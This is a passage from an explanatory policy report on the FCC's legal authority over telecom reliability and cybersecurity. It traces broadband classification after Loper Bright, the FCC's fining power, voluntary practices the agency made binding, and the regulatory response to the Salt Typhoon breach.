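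| Mobile voice | Titles II and III; 911 laws | The same kinds of duty, plus licence conditions | No fundamental change to a licence |
| Internet telephony connected to the public network | 911 laws; ancillary authority | 911 service and outage reports | The FCC has never settled whether Title II applies |
| Mobile broadband | Title III | Service conditions such as data roaming | No common carrier duties |
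| Home broadband | Particular statutes; ancillary authority | Consumer labels; perhaps measures needed to protect voice calls | No Title II duties |
| Cloud companies | Almost none directly | Indirect duties, through rules on the carriers that use them | The FCC usually can't order the cloud company itself to act |
| Equipment suppliers | Laws on radio devices and certain phone systems | Approval of radio equipment, bans on new approvals for listed security risks, direct 911 dialling on office phone systems | No general power over software quality or testing |

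The last row matters for the 1991 failures, because the FCC had no obvious power to make the supplier, DSC, test its software. It could have told Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic, as common carriers, not to install software that hadn't been adequately tested. That would have worked reasonably well, because a supplier has to satisfy its customers. But a cloud company with thousands of customers in other industries may care much less about a rule that applies only to carriers.

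### How broadband came to be outside Title II

Internet access can come under Title II only if it is a "telecommunications service", which carries a customer's information unchanged, rather than an "information service", which lets customers store, process or retrieve information. Broadband does some of both, and the FCC has changed its classification several times.

| FCC decision | Classification | Result in court |
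|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable internet) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | The same court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

The courts could accept opposite answers because *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* describes how the court in Washington approved first one classification and then its reverse. But in 2019 that court criticised the FCC for failing to consider how its 2018 decision would affect public safety. The agency considered the question in 2020 and kept the decision.

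In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its powers, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that ruling to broadband on 2 January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185*. The judges looked for "the best reading of the statute" and held that broadband companies offer only an information service. They also rejected the FCC's attempt to bring mobile broadband under common carrier rules.

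Public interest groups that had defended the FCC's order chose in August 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. One of their lawyers said the decision conflicted with rulings from two other appeals courts and that they expected to raise the issue in a later case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). A future FCC could try again, but it would have to persuade judges that its reading of the law was the best one, which is much harder than showing that it was reasonable.

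Unless Congress acts, the FCC generally has no direct role in regulating home broadband, but it has some power over mobile data under Title III of the Communications Act. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concluded that the FCC would generally have no direct role in either, which is a little too strong for mobile. The court in *Cellco* found that the Act's clear text gave the FCC its Title III power over mobile data, and it reached that conclusion without deferring to the agency. It did defer to the FCC on whether the roaming rule made Verizon a common carrier. *Loper Bright* left older decisions like this one in place, but in a dispute over a new rule, a court would now decide the common-carrier question itself.

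The FCC still has some discretion because Congress sometimes expressly gives agencies a choice, as it does with phrases such as "just and reasonable." *Loper Bright* therefore reduces the FCC's discretion less for ordinary telephone service than for broadband. Attempts to stretch an older law to a new problem are the most vulnerable under the decision. One example is the FCC's January 2025 ruling that a federal wiretap law required carriers to secure their networks. The FCC's 2024 proposal on internet routing also depended on its authority over broadband.

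### The power to fine

A mandate has less effect if the regulator can't collect a penalty, and for two years it was unclear whether the FCC could. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, couldn't impose fines for fraud in its internal proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment gives defendants in such cases the right to a jury. The FCC also decides on fines internally.

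The dispute over the FCC's fines began with mobile carriers selling access to their customers' location data through intermediaries. News reports exposed abuses in 2018, and in 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers paid and appealed, arguing partly that the FCC had denied them a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others upheld the fines on the remaining companies.

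The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The FCC's orders don't finally settle what a company owes, so the agency can issue them without a jury. A fine becomes enforceable in these steps:

1. The FCC notifies the company of the alleged violation, considers its response and issues an order setting the fine.
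2. The company can pay and appeal, as these carriers did, but the appeals court has no jury and largely accepts the FCC's findings of fact.
3. If the company doesn't pay, the FCC refers the case to the Department of Justice, which has five years from the date of the order to sue.
4. A federal trial court hears the case from the beginning, with a jury if the company wants one, and gives no weight to the FCC's findings.
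5. The company has to pay only if the government wins.

In the meantime, the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The carriers replied that this choice was unfair because no company wants to defy its main regulator and the Department of Justice might never sue. The Court found these pressures no worse than those on a criminal defendant deciding whether to plead guilty.

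Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the jury but would have refunded the fines, because the carriers had believed in good faith that they had to pay. The majority didn't decide whether the carriers were owed a refund, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). The Court upheld the result in Verizon's case, and its judgment in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) sent AT&T's case back to the appeals court, where AT&T's other challenges to its fine may still matter.

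The FCC kept its power to issue fines, but carriers now know they can refuse to pay until the government wins in court. The Congressional Research Service expects that more may refuse, though a trial is expensive and can harm a company's reputation. The FCC also depends on the Department of Justice to take them to court, and the department has its own priorities and limited staff.

This could weaken a reliability mandate. In the earlier invented example, a carrier had to face a fine of at least $604,000 a year before it would adopt a $1 million practice that its neighbour had not. If the carrier thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the government will sue and win, the fine must be about $1.2 million a year to have the same effect. A rule that is easy to check helps, because a jury can decide whether a carrier had two cable routes more easily than whether it took "appropriate measures".

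### Is weak authority the reason for voluntary practices?

Some evidence from the early 1990s suggests that the FCC needed new legislation to require carriers to cooperate, since both an FCC official and Edward Markey looked to Congress to create any such duty. But Alfred Sikes presumably thought the agency already had enough power when he threatened to require a mutual aid pact in 1992.

The first council wrote its practices for local and long-distance companies, which were common carriers and so clearly subject to FCC regulation. The timing also counts against weak authority as the main reason the FCC relied so heavily on voluntary practices. Industry councils had written most of the practices by 2005, when *Chevron* still required courts to defer to the agency's reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so the FCC had a better chance of defending a rule then than it does now.

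The FCC's weak authority explains much more about why the newer parts of the list are voluntary. Equipment suppliers share responsibility for more than a third of the entries, but the FCC can't directly make them adopt most of those measures. It also can't directly require many of the home broadband measures from providers. Without a new law, a council may be the only practical way for the FCC to influence these companies.

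Even so, the FCC created some of this weakness itself. It chose to classify cable internet as an information service in 2002 and mobile internet in 2007. When it put broadband under Title II in 2015, it had the power to go further on reliability. It proposed outage reporting for broadband in 2016 but hadn't adopted it by the time it reversed the classification. The reason was probably politics and priorities more than law, since the D.C. Circuit had upheld the agency's Title II authority in 2016.

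The FCC used its authority to require outage reports, more precise emergency alerts and yearly certifications from companies that serve 911 centres. It mostly chose not to tell carriers how to prevent failures in the rest of the telephone network. The claim that the FCC had authority over voice networks and didn't use it is therefore overstated, though it is closer to the truth than the claim that the FCC lacked authority.

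Even where the FCC clearly has authority, a court can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't properly justified, and other parts of the government can block one. The FCC's 2007 rule on backup power, for example, never took effect. The agency had little evidence on which practices prevented outages, which was a good reason to be cautious about making hundreds of them compulsory. But it could have required voice carriers to report which practices they followed, so its failure to gather more evidence is harder to justify.

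## When has the FCC turned voluntary practice into binding rules?

The FCC has made voluntary reliability or security measures binding at least four times since 2007. Each time, it acted after a public failure and argued that voluntary measures hadn't been enough. One of the four rules never took effect.

| | Backup power, 2007 | 911 service, 2013 | Mobile service in disasters, 2022 | Emergency alerts, 2026 |
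|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measure | An NRIC practice | Practices on circuit audits, backup power and monitoring | A framework that large carriers wrote in 2016 | FCC advice on passwords, updates and firewalls |
| Failure | Hurricane Katrina | The June 2012 derecho | Hurricanes, including Michael in 2018 | Hijacked radio broadcasts |
| Evidence on adoption | Carriers' own statements | An inquiry into the 911 failures | A staff review of Hurricane Michael | A national test and a count of exposed devices |
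| New duty | Set hours of backup power | Yearly certification, with alternatives | Roaming, mutual aid and tests | Three security measures, without certification |
| Result | Never took effect | Took effect; revised in 2015 | Took effect | Adopted, with 60 days to comply after publication |

### Backup power after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, an independent panel reviewed the damage to communications for the FCC. Testimony to the panel revealed that the industry hadn't adequately prepared for a disaster of that size, according to the FCC's *Recommendations of the Independent Panel Reviewing the Impact of Hurricane Katrina* (2007). The panel asked the agency to encourage several NRIC practices. Under one, companies "should ensure availability of emergency/backup power" for critical services when the public supply fails. The practice didn't specify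 how many hours backup power should last, and it called for on-site generators only "when appropriate".

NRIC and the panel both wanted the FCC to encourage these practices without requiring them. But NENA, the 911 association, asked it to require backup power in central offices, the buildings that house a local carrier's switches. AT&T said all its central offices already had batteries or generators, and Verizon said automatic backup protected every critical component of its networks. Such statements helped make backup power compulsory, because the FCC took them as a sign that a rule wouldn't be an undue burden.

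That was a reasonable conclusion about central offices, but the FCC also applied the rule to cell sites and other remote equipment, which NENA hadn't mentioned. The rule required carriers to have 24 hours of backup power in central offices and eight hours elsewhere. It exempted small local carriers and regional mobile carriers with no more than 500,000 subscribers.

In the original text, which the FCC (2007) reprinted that October, carriers "must have" a backup source but "should maintain" it for the stated hours. The agency had carelessly used the language of a best practice in the clause on duration, the most important part of the rule.

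CTIA asked for a delay on 31 July 2007, ten days before the rule was due to take effect (FCC, 2007). In October the FCC eased the rule in a second order, also titled *Recommendations of the Independent Panel Reviewing the Impact of Hurricane Katrina* (2007). The revised text let a carrier whose equipment fell short file a certified plan instead (FCC, 2008). The plan had to explain how the carrier would cover the whole area served by that equipment during a power cut, and it could rely on portable generators.

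Mobile carriers challenged the FCC's backup power rule in court. A T-Mobile manager said that eight hours of power at a busy site could require 1,500 pounds of batteries, more than many rooftops could hold, according to HeraldNet's *FCC, cell companies clash over rules on towers' backup power*. One industry estimate put the cost at up to $15,000 a site. Sprint Nextel predicted "staggering and irreparable harm", and a trade association pointed out that batteries can't help a tower destroyed by wind, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Wireless companies fight FCC on backup power for cell towers*.

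The FCC answered that the benefits in an emergency outweighed even a significant cost. Verizon Wireless, which had a history of installing generators and batteries, didn't join the appeal. That is only weak evidence that every carrier could afford the rule, because it would have cost Verizon less than its rivals.

The rule failed because of its paperwork requirements. Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before they collect information from companies. In the original order, the FCC had identified only a separate duty to report on 911 networks as needing that approval. The agency then added compliance plans to make the backup rule easier to meet, which meant that rule needed OMB's approval too. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in early 2008, then declined to decide the case until OMB had acted. OMB rejected the paperwork requirements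 that November, and the FCC gave up the rule.

The court therefore never decided whether the FCC could require backup power. The agency had cited only Section 1 of the Communications Act, which sets out the FCC's general purposes. That would have been weak support after the 2010 Comcast decision, though the FCC could probably have found more specific powers over these carriers.

### 911 certification after the derecho

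In the same 2007 order, the FCC kept separate routes for 911 circuits as a voluntary practice. Nobody had asked for a mandate, and the agency accepted that separate circuits might be "cost-prohibitive in certain cases". It required larger carriers to analyse and report on the reliability of their 911 networks, but did not require them to build anything.

The carriers objected even to that, with AT&T arguing that each 911 centre should decide how to remove weak points from its own network. The FCC replied that a centre ordering separate routes can't see whether the carrier provided them.

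During the derecho of 29 June 2012, seventy-seven 911 centres serving more than 3.6 million people in six states lost some of their connections, according to the FCC's *Impact of the June 2012 Derecho on Communications Networks and Services* (2013). Seventeen lost service completely. One centre estimated that it missed about 1,900 emergency calls.

FCC staff investigated this failure much more thoroughly than the councils had ever surveyed adoption of best practices. They reviewed more than 500 outage reports from 22 companies, interviewed eight communications providers and 28 of the 911 centres, sent six further requests for data, and questioned makers of batteries and generators. In January 2013 they concluded that, in most cases, companies "could and would" have avoided the problems by following best practices and other available guidance.

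State investigators similarly concluded that the 911 failure in Northern Virginia, the worst-hit area, was avoidable and resulted directly from Verizon's failure to maintain its central offices (Virginia State Corporation Commission, *SCC Staff Issues Final Report on 911 Service Outages*, 2013). NBC Washington reported that nobody had tested one backup generator in Arlington County since 2011, although Verizon's procedures called for monthly tests. AT&T's 1991 failure in New York had a similar cause.

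Verizon's chief technology officer replied that the company had since "acted diligently and decisively" and that its performance in Hurricane Sandy that October demonstrated its progress, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FCC faults carriers for 9-1-1 service outages during storm*. Supporters of voluntary practice would expect companies to improve after a public embarrassment, but the FCC wanted them to check their equipment before the next storm.

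In March 2013 the FCC published its proposals in *Improving 9-1-1 Reliability*. It wrote that industry had acknowledged the best practices and carried out many of them to some degree, but that "in too many cases" neither the practices nor any substitute had gone far enough. The FCC offered two main approaches. It could set reliability standards for everyone, or have an officer of each company certify that the company followed best practices and list any exceptions.

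The rule the FCC adopted that December requires companies that serve 911 centres to certify each year whether they have audited their circuits, provided backup power in the relevant central offices and kept separate routes for the links that monitor the network. A company can instead describe an alternative measure or explain why a requirement doesn't apply to it. This option weakens the objection that one rule can't suit every network, which had been central to the dispute over cell sites.

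Practice 0532, on auditing circuits, illustrates how the FCC turned a loose "should" into a duty that it could check.

| | Voluntary practice | 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Network operators in general | Companies that serve 911 centres |
| How often | "Periodically" | Every year |
| If the audit finds a weak point | "Appropriate measures as needed" | Remove it, or tell the FCC what the company did instead |
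| Who answers for it | Nobody in particular | A corporate officer who signs the certification |

The company still chooses much of its own engineering, but it can no longer do nothing without telling the FCC. An officer who has to sign the certification has a reason to ask whether anyone tested the generator. But the certification doesn't prove that the audit was done well, and the FCC has to review the explanations to catch weak alternatives. In 2025 the agency was considering how to adapt its reliability rules to internet-based 911.

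### The mobile carriers' disaster framework

The five largest mobile carriers and CTIA announced their framework in 2016. The carriers promised to let rivals' customers use their networks in a disaster if the networks had spare capacity, and to help one another with equipment. They also agreed to work with local governments, help customers prepare, and let the FCC publish how many cell sites had failed in each county.

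In 2013 the FCC proposed requiring mobile carriers to publish the share of their cell sites that still worked after a disaster. It dropped the proposal once the carriers offered voluntary measures. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' theory that companies can avoid a rule by offering some improvement first.

After Hurricane Michael hit Florida in October 2018, FCC staff found that carriers had restored service too slowly, partly because their roaming arrangements with one another were inadequate. The carriers had thus fallen short on roaming, the first of the framework's voluntary commitments. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, the FCC proposed to turn the framework into rules.

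The FCC made the voluntary framework binding in July 2022. The rules apply to every mobile carrier that runs its own network, including those that had never joined the framework. Carriers must also test their roaming arrangements in advance and, when the FCC asks, report how well the measures worked after a disaster. These additions address a weakness of the voluntary version, which a carrier could join without anyone knowing whether the arrangements would work.

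The large carriers had less reason to fight this rule than the backup power rule, since they had written most of it and had already promised to follow it. The main drawback of trying the voluntary version first was that the FCC took six years to require commitments that carriers were willing to make in 2016. But the FCC also got to see how those commitments worked before requiring them.

### Security rules for emergency alerts

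The Emergency Alert System sends official warnings through radio and television stations and cable systems. Many stations pick up an alert from another station and pass it on, so a false alert can spread from one badly protected station to others.

Hoaxers have exploited this for over a decade. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) describes a fake alert telling viewers in several states that the dead were rising from their graves. In late 2025, hackers broke into equipment at stations in Texas and Virginia and broadcast fake alert tones and obscene language, according to Radio Ink's *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*.

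The FCC had repeatedly asked stations to protect themselves. It emailed them in April 2020 and published advice in August 2022 and November 2025, and attacks continued into 2026. In the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), adopted on 25 June, the agency cited the "apparent inadequacy of voluntary approaches" and made three measures compulsory:

- changing default passwords and using strong ones, or an alternative that is reasonably secure;
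- promptly testing and installing security updates from the manufacturer;
- putting equipment behind a firewall or a similar barrier, so that only authorised people can manage it remotely.

The evidence on adoption was better than in any earlier case. In a 2023 national test, about 23 percent of alert devices ran outdated software or were models that no longer got regular updates. REC Networks, an advocate for small radio stations, found 730 servers on which anyone on the internet could reach the password screen of one maker's device. The National Television Association conceded that many stations had never changed the default password. These findings don't provide adoption rates for all three measures, but the FCC could point to specific neglected precautions instead of guessing from a survey.

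Broadcasters' main association argued that fairly few stations had fallen behind, so the FCC should contact those directly. The FCC replied that it couldn't inspect thousands of stations one by one and might miss some of the vulnerable ones. It added that the system "is only as secure as its weakest link". Kunreuther and Heal described the same problem with airline baggage.

Several large companies said they already had extensive security programmes. As in 2007, the FCC used such claims to argue that a rule would cost little and that sixty days was enough time to comply. The argument was stronger than in 2007 because companies can change passwords much more easily than they can install batteries on roofs.

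The agency estimated the cost at no more than $26 million a year for 25,800 participants, or about $1,000 each. It assumed each would need ten hours a year, the figure it had used in 2022 for a different task, writing and certifying a security plan. It also calculated that the measures would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009 percent of the economy. That threshold is very low, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many attacks the rules will stop.

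These rules are much narrower than the FCC's 2022 proposal, which would have required alert participants and mobile carriers to adopt a full cybersecurity plan and certify it every year. National Public Radio said the FCC had underestimated the cost by a factor of ten or more, and the agency later admitted that its estimate covered writing a plan but not carrying it out. Oxenford (2026), in *FCC Adopts Order to Secure EAS System*, contrasts the proposal's yearly filing with the three-point plan the FCC adopted.

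Without certification, small stations have less paperwork, but the FCC will have a harder time learning which ones comply. It may learn of a neglected firewall only after an attack, just as it learned of the untested generator only after a failure. A yearly one-page statement on the three measures would have cost far less than the full plan and given the agency a list of stations to follow up with.

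### What the cases share, and failures that led to no rule

All four rules applied to companies the FCC already regulated, and each followed a failure that the public could easily understand. The quality of the evidence varied much more. In 2007 the FCC relied heavily on carriers' assurances that they already had backup power, while in 2013 it had a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Of those two, only the 2013 rule survived, but it was also cheaper and more flexible, so the better evidence may not be why.

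The FCC has often left measures voluntary after a serious failure. After the 1991 outages, it required carriers to report outages but imposed no general duty to prevent them. After Katrina, it declined to require status reports during disasters, because the voluntary reports had arrived on time and a fixed system might not suit the next crisis. It made these reports mandatory only in 2024. It also made no rule on separate 911 circuits after Katrina, although the panel had highlighted the practice. The FCC then had little evidence of how many carriers were not following the practice, and some emerged only after the derecho.

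In 2016 a CSRIC V group found that an attacker might block the alerts that mobile carriers send to phones, change them or send false ones from a fake base station. Ten years later the FCC left the security of these alerts to best practices because nobody had reported a successful attack of these kinds. CSRIC had recommended this approach, and CTIA and ATIS wanted it too. The lack of reported attacks is a fair reason to doubt that an expensive rule would be worth the money now. But this approach means the FCC is waiting for a failure before it acts, and a false alert on every phone in a city could do far more harm than one on a local radio station.

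The FCC loosened its approach in other ways in the June 2026 order. It formally ended the 2022 proposal and decided not to require reports of unauthorised access to alert systems, since another federal agency was writing broader rules on reporting cyber incidents. It also proposed to let stations run the alert system in software instead of on dedicated equipment, which broadcasters had requested in 2025. However, it proposed to go further than the three measures by requiring stations to reject internet-delivered alerts that have no digital signature, the code that proves who sent an alert. Stations can still broadcast such alerts.

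## What became of the carriers' voluntary cybersecurity assurances?

In June 2014 FCC chairman Tom Wheeler offered carriers an alternative to cybersecurity rules. They could manage risks in their own way if they could show the FCC that this worked. Wheeler wanted an arrangement that would adapt faster than regulation but still produce results the agency could measure, and he said those results would decide what it did next. Carriers had not had to show that the reliability practices worked, so this was a harder test of voluntary practice.

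### What carriers promised in 2015

The arrangement built on a framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in February 2014 for companies that run essential services. The framework sorts cybersecurity work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Under each function it lists results a company might aim for, such as limiting who can get into a system. The company assesses where it stands on each result, sets a target and plans how to reach it.

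For example, a carrier might find that its engineers can change the settings of its main routers with only a password. It could set a target of multi-factor authentication, which also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from another device. But it could also decide that passwords were good enough and still be using the framework. NIST left the targets to each company because it was writing for organizations ranging from hospitals to power stations.

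In March 2015 a CSRIC IV working group reported on how to adapt the framework to broadcast, cable, satellite, mobile and landline networks. It proposed three kinds of assurance to satisfy Wheeler's condition.

| Assurance | What the FCC could learn | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential meetings between the FCC and individual companies | A company's own account of its risks and how it manages them | Almost nothing |
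| Reporting on cybersecurity across the whole sector | General progress, but not the position of any one carrier | General progress, if someone publishes it |
| Participation in a federal outreach programme that promoted the framework | Which companies showed an interest | The same |

The meetings were potentially the most useful, because FCC staff could ask a carrier directly whether everyone who managed its routers needed a second proof of identity. A report on the whole sector doesn't provide that information about each carrier. If nine large carriers took the precaution and a tenth didn't, it would be accurate to report that most had, but a hacker could still get in through the tenth.

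How far carriers kept these promises is much less clear. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had started the outreach programme in 2014, so companies could join it regardless of what the council recommended. The FCC doesn't appear to have published a count of the company meetings or a summary of what it learned from them. Confidentiality made it easier for carriers to be frank about their weaknesses, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the most important assurance achieved anything.

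### The change of policy in 2017

In January 2017, days before Wheeler left office, the FCC's public safety bureau published the white paper *Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. The bureau argued that competition alone wouldn't make carriers spend enough on security, and that the FCC should be ready to step in where voluntary measures left too much risk. Ajit Pai became chairman that month, and the bureau withdrew the paper in February.

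Wheeler's offer had depended on a chairman who would regulate if the results were poor, and carriers had little reason to expect a cybersecurity rule from Pai. Pai had a reasonable argument that Congress had never put the FCC in charge of cybersecurity and that other agencies knew more about it. But a company can agree to meet its regulator without a statute requiring it, so doubts about the FCC's powers were no reason to lose interest in the assurances. The agency could have kept asking carriers the same questions every year and built up a record of their answers, which would have been very useful in 2024.

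### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, the public learned that hackers had been inside the networks of major American carriers, in some cases for years. US officials attribute the campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, to the Chinese government. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that the hackers got into at least nine large telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Jacobs's *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* gives a much higher figure of more than 200 American phone and internet providers. The two figures may count different things, since the first covers only large companies, but the gap is wide enough that the total remains uncertain.

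The hackers took call records, which are valuable to a spy even without the conversations because they show whom a person spoke to, when, for how long and from where. In some cases the hackers also intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

American officials were worried enough that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) urged people to use encrypted messaging instead of ordinary texts, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FCC in its February 2025 *Opposition to Petition for Reconsideration*. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, blamed the systems that carriers must maintain so that police can carry out wiretaps. It had long warned that these systems would also attract hackers.

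The wiretap systems can't be the whole explanation, because removing all of them would still have left the carriers' routers exposed. A September 2025 advisory from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by Federal News Network, described hackers who focus on the large routers at the core of a carrier's network and on those at its edges. The hackers often alter the routers to keep long-term access, and they use compromised devices and trusted connections to move into other networks.

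The best evidence on the carriers' own part in this comes from officials and senators. Officials in the Biden administration said the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese" if carriers had taken some minimum measures. They named four:

- secure settings on equipment;
- up-to-date software patches;
- monitoring designed to notice unusual behaviour;
- multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts.

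Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden made a similar complaint in a letter to DHS and the Director of National Intelligence. They wrote that in some cases carriers had used the same login details on several pieces of network equipment and had not set up multi-factor authentication for their most powerful administrator accounts.

None of these precautions was new in 2024. Practice 8035 on the voluntary list already called for a policy on software patches, and a carrier that used the NIST framework seriously would have had to think about who could log in to its routers. The carriers concerned either hadn't followed this advice or had followed it in a way that left the gaps open.

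Still, the evidence is limited, because the officials and both senators wanted tougher rules and didn't publish a carrier-by-carrier account of what was missing. A determined foreign government might have got in anyway, and the officials claimed only that better security would have made that harder. The episode shows more clearly that, ten years after Wheeler asked for measurable results, the government was learning about missing precautions from an investigation into a breach.

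### The January 2025 ruling

The FCC responded on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration. It based its response on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the 1994 law that requires carriers to build their networks so that police can lawfully intercept calls. Under section 105, a carrier must ensure that any interception on its premises can be activated only with lawful authorization and the involvement of one of its employees.

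The FCC's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Section 105 applies to "any interception". Congress had changed the wording from a narrower version, which covered only interceptions that a court had ordered or the law otherwise authorized.
2. The duty therefore covers illegal interceptions too, including those by a foreign hacker.
3. A carrier can't prevent hackers from intercepting calls if they can take over its equipment.
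4. The carrier must therefore secure its network against unlawful access and interception.

The FCC issued this as a declaratory ruling, which states what an existing law means, so it could bind carriers at once without public comment. At the same time, the FCC proposed detailed rules that would require carriers to write a plan for managing cybersecurity risks and certify every year that they had done so. Those rules could take effect only after public comment and another vote.

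Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC on 18 February to reconsider its ruling. They argued that Congress had imposed a narrow duty to help police with lawful intercepts, whatever technical standards a carrier used to secure its network, and that the FCC was trying to turn this duty into general cybersecurity regulation. EPIC answered that the ruling required only enough security to stop a carrier's wiretap equipment from making its customers less safe, and that protecting privacy had been one of Congress's stated aims in 1994.

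The first two steps of the FCC's argument are fairly strong, because the change of wording has to mean something. The last step is weaker, because a duty to control when someone can activate an interception supports strong protection for the wiretap system and for equipment that can reach it, but less clearly supports a duty to secure every part of a carrier's network. EPIC itself acknowledged in a footnote that the ruling might in practice make most voice providers adopt the measures, though it denied that this made the ruling an overreach. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC would have had to convince a court that its interpretation was the best one.

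EPIC also called the ruling a stopgap and asked the FCC to suspend the wiretap systems until carriers had fixed them. This would have removed one target, but police would have lost a tool they use with court approval. The FCC didn't take up the idea.

### The reversal of November 2025

In December 2024, the month before he became chairman, Commissioner Brendan Carr called the breach the most significant and far-reaching cyber incident in the country's history. But on 20 November 2025 the FCC voted two to one, along party lines, to revoke the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules.

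The majority said that the ruling exceeded the agency's authority and applied a wiretap law too broadly, to carriers' entire networks. It objected that the previous commission had settled important questions without public input. It also thought the approach would work badly because carriers would concentrate on fixed checklists while hackers changed their methods. It wanted instead to cooperate with carriers and adopt narrower rules with a firmer legal basis.

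The complaint about public input was fair. A general duty to secure a network leaves a carrier guessing how much security is enough, and the usual comment process could have let the FCC work that out. But this was a reason to continue with the proposed rules, which were open to comment, and the majority withdrew those too.

The argument about checklists is weaker. The measures missing in Salt Typhoon were basics, such as a second proof of identity for administrators, that carriers could have used years earlier and still need now. Hackers do change their methods, and a rule that named a particular detection program would soon be out of date, but a short rule on these basics would leave carriers free to change everything else. The proposal the FCC withdrew would have let each carrier write its own plan rather than follow a fixed checklist, though a carrier could have certified a poor plan.

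According to Jacobs, the majority pointed to voluntary work that carriers had done with CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) since the breach. The carriers had:

- shared more information about threats;
- installed updated detection tools more widely across their networks;
- strengthened the protection of important equipment, including submarine cables, core routers and the interfaces that engineers use to manage them.

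FCC leaders expected further cooperation to bring faster patching and stricter separation of wiretap systems from the rest of the network. In an October letter, lawyers for several telecom associations warned that the January ruling would "significantly undermine" this kind of partnership. The associations also said that mandatory rules would take engineers away from fighting live intrusions to fill in compliance paperwork.

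These measures are relevant, and some go beyond the minimum that officials had found missing. Carriers also had strong reasons to act in the months after a national scandal, so they need not have been bluffing. But they improved their networks while the ruling was in force and investigators were watching. A carrier that lets its patching slip in three years will have broken only a promise to the FCC, and the agency has no yearly statement from carriers to compare with what it finds after the next breach.

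Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, dissented. She argued that agreements the FCC couldn't enforce wouldn't stop hackers working for a foreign state, and that if voluntary cooperation were enough, Salt Typhoon wouldn't have happened. The carriers' cooperation with the government became much closer after the breach, so the earlier failure doesn't prove that the new arrangement will fail, although carriers had also promised closer cooperation in 2015.

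Warner and other Democrats made a similar criticism. They warned that voluntary codes without penalties would let China continue its hacking unhindered.

### Where the same FCC preferred rules

Carr's FCC has supported some cybersecurity mandates. In defending the reversal, its leaders cited a requirement that submarine cable licensees maintain cybersecurity risk plans as an example of the targeted rules they wanted. Seven months after the vote, the agency also adopted its security rule for emergency alert equipment.

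These cases differ legally because the FCC licenses submarine cables and has long run the alert system, whereas its power over the security of a carrier's whole network was in dispute. The alert rule is also short and specific. But its measures on passwords and updates closely resemble precautions that officials wanted from carriers. Small radio stations now have a clearer legal duty to patch their alert equipment than the largest carriers have to patch their core routers. The FCC could have proposed an equally short list for carriers, at least for the equipment that handles voice calls, where its powers are strongest.

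The FCC has mostly continued to give carriers advice. In January 2026 it issued a notice encouraging communications companies to protect themselves against ransomware, which criminals use to lock up a company's data and demand payment, but the notice created no new duties. The FCC then asked CSRIC X to study ransomware and persistent hackers, in a group that Verizon co-chairs. Verizon should know better than most what went wrong in Salt Typhoon, but it also has an interest in whether the group recommends anything compulsory.

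Some in Congress also favoured partnership. Twelve days after the FCC's vote, a Senate subcommittee held the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2025). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the full committee, said that foresight and agility don't come from "outdated checklists and top-down regulations", according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz*. USTelecom, the carriers' trade group, wanted Congress to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Its head of cybersecurity, Robert Mayer, testified that renewal would keep threat reporting rapid and safe, according to USTelecom's *Effective Cybersecurity Requires “a Whole-of-Society” Approach*.

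Sharing information helps most when an attack is new, because one carrier's warning can protect the others, as it might have in 1991. It helps less with basic precautions, such as requiring administrators to use more than a password, because carriers already know about them.

### The Warner-Cruz bill

On 24 September 2026, Warner and Cruz introduced a bill that would write the voluntary approach into law. Cruz said it would avoid "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Less than a year earlier, Warner had criticised the FCC for relying on voluntary codes, but he now called the bill "a good start" (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). He may have concluded that a voluntary scheme was the most a Republican committee chairman would support.

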